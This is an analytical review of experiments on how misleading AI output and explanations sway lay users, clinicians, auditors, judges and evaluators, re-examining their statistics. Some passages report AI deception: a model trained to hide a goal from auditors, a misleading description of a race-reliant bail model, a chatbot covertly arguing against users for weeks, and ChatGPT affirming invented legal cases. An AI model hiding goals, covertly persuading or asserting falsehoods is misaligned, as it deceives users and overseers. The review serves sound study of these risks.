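In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They were randomly assigned to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation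 arguing that the answer was correct, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% |

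Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shown in the last column. Because half the answers were wrong, it can be calculated from the other two columns. For the answer-only group, it is

54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%.

The answer-only group has the highest figure in the column, so by the researchers' measure, every kind of explanation reduced false trust. They attribute the group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made knowledge about equally limited in the other groups.

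The share of wrong answers accepted is a more direct measure of harm. It was 3.8 percentage points higher with one-sided explanations than with none. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, since 25 people judged four each. If these judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.542 × 0.458 / 100 + 0.580 × 0.420 / 100) = 0.070, or 7.0 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 3.8 ± 1.96 × 7.0, from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. For reasoning traces, the difference was −0.2 points, and the interval is just as wide. The true intervals are probably wider, because four judgements by one person provide less information than four judgements by different people. The researchers would have needed about 2,700 judgements of wrong answers in each group, from nearly 700 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference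 of 3.8 points.

The benefit of showing arguments on both sides is also uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower with two-sided arguments than with no explanation, but the interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7. It was 11.1 points lower than with one-sided explanations, but that interval also includes zero. Two-sided arguments are worth testing on a much larger group, especially since acceptance of right answers was higher with them.

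The clearest differences in the table are in how often participants accepted right answers. They did so 14.6 percentage points more often with traces than without any explanation, and 13.6 points more often with one-sided explanations. The intervals for these differences only just exclude zero, even before allowing for repeated judgements by the same people. Still, the differences cast doubt on the claim that traces and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative. Without an explanation, people accepted right answers only 6.2 points more often than wrong ones. With traces, the gap was 21.0 points, about the same as with arguments on both sides.

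The payments lead to a similar conclusion. Each participant saw four right AI answers and four wrong ones, and each set of four was worth a dollar in total. Taking the percentages at face value, one-sided explanations cost people about 4 cents through wrong answers they accepted and gained them about 14 cents through right ones, so they ended up slightly better off even though half the AI's answers were wrong. The same changes in acceptance could do net harm where accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one, such as when the AI recommends sending a patient home.

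### What participants read and what they chose

An explanation can mislead people through its content only if they read it, and most of these experiments didn't measure reading directly. Xu and colleagues asked participants about it, and 1,214 (75%) of the 1,608 people whose page had a summary said they had noticed and read it. If the others were unaffected, the shift in attitude among readers was about 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the whole group. But some people may have read the summary without realising that it came from an AI system. The pattern of results stayed the same when the researchers excluded everyone who was wrong about whether their page had an AI summary.

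Spitzer and colleagues made participants wait a few seconds before they could move on, which shows only that the explanation stayed on the screen. Participants' accuracy also differed between correct and wrong explanations, which is better evidence that people read them. Both kinds had a limit of three sentences, so they probably looked much alike at a glance. The difference in accuracy therefore suggests that at least some people took in the content, but it doesn't show how many. If only half did, and the explanations had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who did would be about 13 percentage points.

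Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment may not have read the reasoning traces closely. The researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes for each problem, its trace and several questions. Participants found the traces helpful in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They may have rated traces as helpful because they had followed the reasoning, or because they already agreed with the answer. Participants accepted wrong answers at similar rates with and without traces, but this doesn't show that a trace would be harmless to someone who studied it.

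The experiments give good evidence that misleading AI output can change what lay people believe, especially when the verdict itself is wrong or a summary gives only one side. There is much less evidence about whether it changes their choices. The clearest case is the building experiment, in which a faulty explanation led people to reject correct advice and lose a few pence. Participants knew little about architecture and had almost nothing to lose. A doctor deciding on a scan has far more relevant knowledge and far more at stake, and could be better at spotting a bad explanation or quicker to reject good advice because of one.

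## Experiments with clinicians and other trained users

Training could protect a doctor by teaching her the right answer, or by helping her see that the evidence on the screen is wrong. The experiment closest to the clot case suggests that the early years of training may not be enough for either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast patients, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the judgement of two breast radiologists and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one randomly assigned version of each case and chose annual screening, a follow-up scan, more imaging or a biopsy.

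The ten residents who had not completed a rotation in breast imaging made the recommended choice in 77.3% of cases with the right figure and 45.3% with the wrong one. For patients with cancer, their correct choices fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. The ten who had completed the rotation made the recommended choice in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. They made only 75 choices under each condition, so the true fall for this group could still be about 10 points.

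This is a large effect on the junior residents' decisions, measured against a faithful display. But each figure came with a sentence of "AI interpretation" that changed to match it, and the researchers counted that sentence as the AI's suggestion. A junior who chose annual screening for a patient with cancer may have believed the number or just done what the sentence implied. The set-up also favoured the senior residents. The reports described the findings in words, so anyone who knew what those words meant could see that the figure didn't fit. The errors were also larger than the clot assistant's 25 points. The median confidence in the wrong figures was 1 out of 5 among seniors and 3 among juniors.

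An older experiment gives less reason to think that experience protects people from AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. Because the experiment varied the recommendation, it measured the effect of wrong advice on specialists but not the separate effect of misleading evidence.

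### Explanations that promote a wrong answer

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 exam questions with no explanation, with correct AI explanations or with misleading ones. The students had finished their basic courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. In a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) gives each group's accuracy and the share of its errors in which students chose the wrong option that the misleading explanations promoted. The other values in the table are calculated from those figures.

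| Explanation shown | Chose the correct option | Chose the promoted wrong option | Chose another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 27% |

Compared with no explanation, misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points but raised the share of students choosing the promoted option by 44 points. Most of the students whose answers changed would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy alone badly understates how much the explanations changed students' choices. If the questions had five options, as such questions often do, students without help were close to guessing, and their accuracy could not fall much further.

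Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations hurt more than correct ones help. That conclusion looks odd given the table, because students who followed correct explanations as readily as misleading ones would have scored around 64%, not 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option, although the researchers matched the two kinds for length and format. In that case, the explanations differed in how directly they recommended an answer as well as in whether they were true. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences because no group saw a suggested answer without an explanation.

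Students rated their confidence at about 1.9 out of 3 with either kind of explanation and 1.42 without an explanation. In the misleading group, confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so students could not have used their own doubts to decide which answers to check.

### Adding an explanation to the same advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated the effect of explanation from that of advice. They paid 257 medical students to choose drugs for patients in 15 written cases, with five options each. Students spread 100 percentage points across the options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their answers. The advice was right 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see only the advice and others to see it with the model's medical reasoning.

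Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Weighting by how often each occurred gives

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points,

a net gain. A different version of the paper by Khanna and colleagues puts the two effects at 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis.

The researchers also varied whether the advice named one drug or gave probabilities for two, such as 70% and 30%. They expected probabilities to make students more cautious. But when the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it named one drug. Expressing modest confidence may therefore not protect users when wrong advice comes with a fluent explanation.

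A dermatology experiment led from Columbia University allows the same comparison. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. With an explanation from a language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. These figures, the ones most often quoted, combine the effects of the prediction and the explanation. With only the prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. The explanation therefore added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss.

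Given those numbers, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In this experiment, the AI was right 83% of the time. The explanation could still do net harm if it led people to miss more melanomas.

These two experiments show the effect of adding an explanation to advice that may be wrong, but neither compares a misleading explanation with a faithful one for the same advice. An explanation can accurately reflect a model's reasoning and still support the wrong drug, and making such an explanation more faithful would not remove the harm.

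### Specialists and faulty explanations

Radiologists can test an explanation against far more knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in place. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, with the top entry counted as the model's diagnosis in the list format.

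| GPT-4's output | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

In every format except the list, radiologists' agreement with the model depended mostly on whether its diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis less often in two of the formats, as lay participants did in the building experiment, but not with step-by-step reasoning. These results are not firm evidence about the effect of explanations, because the researchers did not assign the errors to cases. The rows contain different patients, and GPT-4 may well have given wrong explanations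 more often for the harder cases.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above those working alone and 7.2 above those given the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but the table gives little support for that, since radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with either format. Both groups caught many more errors than radiologists who saw the list, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

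The formats also changed the advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered briefly. One extra correct case could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, they still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016). But when they kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, they found no significant advantage, and radiologists with the list scored slightly higher than those with the reasoning. This second analysis used fewer cases, and those were the ones where help matters least, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning format helped apart from its effect on accuracy.

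A small experiment on insulin doses came closer to changing only the evidence. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, showed eight hospital doctors an AI's recommended dose and the ten factors that supposedly influenced it most, such as recent blood sugar. In 10 cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the factors and their effects without telling the doctors. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four doctors with one to three years of experience.

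The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse doses. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to real or shuffled explanations. With four doctors at each level, one unusual doctor could have caused much of the difference.

The researchers had adjusted the "correct" explanations to agree with medical knowledge, for instance by ruling out the claim that rising blood sugar had lowered the recommended dose. If the model did respond to blood sugar that way, the adjustment hid a fault in the model and made the explanation medically sensible but unfaithful to how the model worked.

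### Training in AI, and warnings

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT's mistakes. The 44 physicians worked in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

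*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Physicians who received flawed recommendations also chose the correct leading diagnosis in a smaller share of cases, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

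Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, reasoning scores on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points among those who consulted it. Both assumptions are surely too simple, but a 14-point average drop can result from a much larger drop among the people who read the bad advice.

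Physicians in the trial could still be misled by wrong recommendations after taking the course. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial compared wrong recommendations with right ones, and did not test right recommendations accompanied by false evidence.

A warning is much easier to provide than a 20-hour course. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested in a randomised trial whether such a notice changes how medical students take diagnostic advice. As the title indicates, the warning did not work. The trial varied the warning but did not examine the quality of the evidence. Even a warning that students took seriously would have limited value, because the same sentence accompanies every answer and could make a doctor discount a correct risk figure as much as an inflated one.

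### Why studies of physicians seem to disagree

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with the predictions. This is the strongest apparent support for the idea that physicians can resist AI errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI (biomedical informatics), describes expertise as a firewall. But Dratsch's specialists and Qazi's AI-trained physicians did much worse when given wrong advice.

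| Users | Cases with wrong AI output | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 12 of 40 | 82%, AI right | 46% |
| Senior residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | About half | 91%, AI right | 89% |
| Junior residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | About half | 77%, AI right | 45% |
| AI-trained physicians (Qazi and colleagues) | 3 of 6 | 85%, AI right | 73% over all six cases |
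| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | About 2.5 of 12 | 12%, no AI | Almost unchanged |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The primary care physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so copying wrong predictions could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the score, although a patient might have received a different treatment. The lay participants chose between two options and started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

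The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first answers were right about 33% of the time with its help, so they must have put something else first in more than half the cases where the AI was right. Some of their resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to replace their own diagnosis with the AI's. A similar reluctance may explain the results of a trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

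Xu and colleagues counted the people who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, as a direct measure of deference. But this count mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two or three cases in a row wrong about three-quarters of the time, even without looking at the AI. Medical students were more deferential than physicians by this count (p = 0.037), but that may be because they knew less dermatology.

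Experience seems to help, though the evidence is uneven. It made a large difference among breast-imaging residents and a smaller one among Dratsch's radiologists, even the most experienced of whom were wrong more often than right when the AI misled them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports no reliable difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, possibly because many of the qualified ones were new to the job. People who know more can also have more to lose from wrong advice. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the more competent students who were suitably unsure of their answers lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation.

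The frequency and order of errors probably matter too. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten mammograms on which every suggestion was right, so they had a reason to trust the system before it started to fail. Dusunceli Atman's residents saw right and wrong figures in random order from the start, and about half were wrong. A resident who knew the subject could have learned within a few cases to ignore the figures. Hospitals probably wouldn't keep an assistant that failed half the time, so the errors their doctors meet will be rarer and perhaps harder to spot.

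Some errors are also easier to check than others. A written report that describes a typical cancer clearly contradicts a low risk figure. A radiologist who sees a wrong grade beside a mammogram has to find the contradiction in the image, which can seem to fit the grade if it is ambiguous. The clot assistant could make both kinds of error. A doctor can check a false claim about an earlier clot against the patient's record, but has no similar way to check whether 40% is too high.

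The timing of advice may also matter for physicians. In the dermatology experiment, showing physicians the AI's answer and explanation before they formed their own view raised the share counted as deferential by 19 points. Their final accuracy was no lower than that of physicians who diagnosed first, so the result is a reason to test the order of presentation but doesn't prove that showing the AI's answer first harms patients.

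Sánchez reviewed trials of AI in diagnosis and judged that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with design limits, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The table supports that caution, since it shows that physicians can follow wrong AI output even after long training but gives no single figure for how often they will.

### People who judge models

An explanation can also help a user decide whether to trust the model at all. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. For a biased model, they highlighted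 areas unrelated to the disease.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.3 points that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment varied the explanation separately from the prediction, but only the prediction was misleading. The heatmaps showed that something was wrong with the model, and most clinicians either missed this or did not know how to interpret it. Correcting a misleading display may therefore do little for users who can't interpret a faithful one.

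When auditors and developers judge a model, their judgment can affect everyone the model is later used on. *"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) studied such judgments with 47 people who had legal training. The researchers built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and described it with sets of simple rules. One description named race and gender. Others reproduced the model's predictions closely but replaced race and gender with features correlated with them. People who saw a misleading description were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model.

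This experiment isolates the effect of misleading evidence better than most of the clinical experiments do, because the model stayed the same and only the description of it changed. Participants judged whether they trusted the model, which is closer to the real decision of someone who approves or rejects models than to that of a doctor treating a patient. But no real bail decisions depended on their answers, and they had only the description to go on. An auditor with access to the model could have tested it directly by changing a defendant's race in the input.

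People with technical training can still misread such output. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. They concluded that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. A developer who misreads an accurate chart could approve a faulty model.

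*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and four teams who did not know the goal tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. This suggests that access can change an auditor's verdict. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as use interpretability tools, so the tools alone may not explain their success. No team received deliberately distorted interpretability output, so the exercise does not show whether such output would have led the auditors to clear the model.

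## Evidence from real use

The people in these experiments judged cases that researchers had prepared, usually with little at stake. In ordinary use, people choose what to ask an AI system, work at their own pace and face the consequences. Field experiments, which randomise what people see while they do something close to normal work, provide the best evidence of cause and effect in such settings. Usage logs and reports of individual cases cover far more real decisions, but they make it harder to tell what caused a decision.

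### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, receives more applications than its staff can easily screen. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals for its 2024 health challenge and asked 228 people to decide whether each should advance. Of the 228 people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

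Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and the same recommendation with written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions. The table gives the results, partly calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
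| Agreed with the AI, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI said fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when the AI said fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Passed the proposal | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the reasons added only 2 more. As with the false headlines, most of the effect came from the recommendation itself. The reasons mattered mainly when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, such as whether it was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time, where they raised agreement by 12 points (p = 0.006). They made no reliable difference to agreement with rejections on factual criteria, such as whether the team had built a prototype. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

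The researchers judged the quality of people's decisions by comparing them with ratings from outside judges. In the first version of the paper, people who saw only the AI's recommendation picked better proposals than people who also saw its reasons or people who had no AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that both groups with AI did better than people without it, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, says that in the newest version, only the recommendation without reasons improved decisions. The results differ on whether people who saw reasons did better than people with no AI, but none of the analyses found that adding reasons led to better decisions than the recommendation alone.

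The reasons may even have done harm when GPT-4 rejected a good proposal. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi says that evaluators overrode these mistakes 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time when they also saw reasons. This large difference probably comes from only a few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 rejected, the reasons raised agreement with it by only about 5 points, from 60% to 65%. If the reasons had no effect on proposals that deserved rejection, a 40-point change on the good proposals would produce that rise only if about an eighth of the 28, or three or four, were good. One or two unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the result.

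The experiment did not isolate the effect of misleading reasons, because nobody made the reasons misleading on purpose and no group saw corrected ones. Some of GPT-4's reasons may well have been wrong. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that the programme later put into use. In 53% of the cases where staff and the tool both rejected a proposal, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was incorrect. A field experiment could isolate the effect of wrong reasons by showing some evaluators the tool's reasons for proposals like these and showing others the reasons after staff had corrected them.

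The setting was also less natural than the term "field experiment" suggests. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal, which probably encouraged people to accept the AI's view. About 63 people judged each proposal, whereas MIT Solve normally uses two, so participants had little reason to think that a proposal's success depended on them. Even people without AI advice could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so the experiment can't show what evaluators would do with no AI at all.

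### Risk scores at bail hearings

In the Wisconsin bail trial, giving judges a risk assessment in real cases raised their agreement with its recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%. If the assessment moved no decisions away from its recommendation, it changed about a fifth of the 30.1% that would otherwise have gone against it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of preliminary data, found that a risk score had little overall effect on judges' decisions, though there were some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

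Whether the score made decisions more accurate, the question that Ben-Michael and colleagues took up later, is harder to answer than it sounds, because nobody learns how a person held on cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment gets round the problem. Suppose that in each group of 100 arrestees, N would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups. The number who face cash bail needlessly is

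needless bail = N − correct releases,

so N cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other. If judges with the score correctly release 52 people and judges without it 50, the score has spared two people in every 100 from needless bail, whatever N is.

The same reasoning lets a hospital compare missed clots without scanning every patient. If it randomly showed its doctors either 40% or 15% for the same kind of patient, both groups would have about as many clots per 100 patients. Suppose scans found 12 clots per 100 patients in the first group and 10 in the second. If the scans are accurate and the groups are large, doctors must have missed about two more clots per 100 patients in the second group.

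The researchers have since run a second trial of the same score in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the Utah trial to compare decisions by judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone, adjusting for everything the judges could see, including the text of police affidavits. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

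An error in a score could be harmful even if showing the score has only a modest effect on average. When a score agrees with a judge's own view, the judge will decide as they would have without it, and those cases pull the average effect towards zero. A wrong score might change decisions much more often. To find out, researchers would have to compare wrong scores with corrected ones. The Wisconsin trial didn't do this, and a court might reasonably refuse to allow it.

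### Eight weeks with a chatbot

A bail hearing or a screening session is a single encounter, but many people use the same AI system every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

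Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert effect could therefore be zero or as high as about 0.12, but it is clearly far smaller than that of the open conversation.

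A prediction about longer use based only on the open conversation could have been badly wrong. If the effects of one such conversation a week had added up, attitudes would have moved by 2.9 standard deviations in eight weeks. Such effects also fade, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But fading can't explain the whole gap, since 40% of 0.36 is 0.14, still about four times the effect of the covert arguments.

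Exposure may explain more of the difference between the two effects. In a survey experiment, everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one, while in ordinary use the subject may hardly come up. If only one person in ten raised the policy, and the covert arguments affected nobody else, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who raised it, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. If everyone raised it often, covert argument must be very weak. The two averages alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

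Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about politics, since people can talk to a chatbot for weeks about other things. It applies less well to the clot assistant, because a doctor who opens it for a patient with chest pain is asking about the very subject on which it is wrong, and she will see the inflated figure every time.

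Single-session studies can also miss harms that develop slowly. *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, describes an MIT study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they tried to tell real news items from fakes. People were 21% more likely to be right with an AI assistant's help. But by the fourth week, their results without it were 15.3% worse than at the start, although about a quarter of them believed they were improving. Unless a similar group spent the four weeks without the assistant, boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. If the assistant did cause it, long use could leave people less able to notice when a display is wrong.

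### Clicks and message counts

Logs record what people do when no one has assigned them a task. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to search pages that had one. This fits the low rates of checking in the citation experiment and among ChatGPT users.

The 1% figure is good evidence that opening the source rarely protects people from a misleading summary, since almost nobody opens it. It doesn't show how often the summaries misled people. A user might have known the answer already, checked it elsewhere or had no decision to make. Click logs record the same thing for a user who trusted a false summary and one who ignored it, since neither opened the source.

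In Pew's log, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was an AI summary and on 15% when there was none. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google decides which searches get one and shows them more often for full questions than for searches of one or two words. Someone who types a full question may want a short answer, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site. The two kinds of search might have led to different numbers of clicks even if Google had never introduced summaries.

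The same difficulty can arise inside a randomised experiment. Lane and colleagues logged mouse clicks for most of their evaluators. Among people who saw reasons for a rejection on factual grounds, those who clicked more were more likely to override it. The researchers had randomised the reasons but not the clicking, so closer reading may have exposed the AI's mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have clicked around for material to support their view.

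Other logs count only exposure. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI systems that text American voters using material supplied by a campaign. One Democratic firm says it has sent more than 3 million messages this election cycle, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. These numbers can't show whether the conversations changed any votes. Voters who reply to a campaign are likely to be more interested in politics than those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't help much. The firm could learn more by not texting a random tenth of its list and comparing that group's turnout with everyone else's, since American states record whether each voter turned out.

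In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that AI is highly persuasive in studies, yet nobody has seen it persuade the public outside them, and concludes that the study results don't carry over. The eight-week experiment supports some of that scepticism. But the lack of visible effects is weak evidence by itself. Unless we knew how a campaign would have done without AI conversations, one that gained a point from them would look much like one that gained nothing.

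### Invented cases in court

Reports of individual cases can show how misleading AI evidence affected a real decision. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

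We can be fairly sure that the lawyers would not have cited these decisions if the display had been faithful, because a lawyer who knows that a decision doesn't exist has strong reasons not to cite it. We can therefore conclude without an experiment that the invented citations changed what the lawyers filed. A case report about the clot assistant would rarely be so clear, because a doctor who ordered a scan after seeing 40% might also have ordered it after seeing 15%.

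The loss is less obvious than the changed decision. The lawyers paid a fine and became notorious, but their client may have lost nothing. The judge also dismissed his lawsuit because he had sued too late, and genuine citations might not have saved it.

Such cases don't give a rate, however many there are. Suppose courts have caught 1,000 filings with invented citations. That is one in 20 if lawyers used AI research in 20,000 filings, but one in 10,000 if they used it in 10 million. Courts don't record how many filings relied on AI, and they never hear about the lawyers who also saw a misleading display but looked up the citation, found nothing and deleted it.

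The cases that come to light are also unrepresentative. Opposing lawyers look up the decisions cited against them, so they often notice when one doesn't exist. They are less likely to catch a real decision that the AI has described a little too favourably. Court records may therefore make invented sources look like the main problem, although the citation audits found many more real sources that failed to support the text than invented ones.

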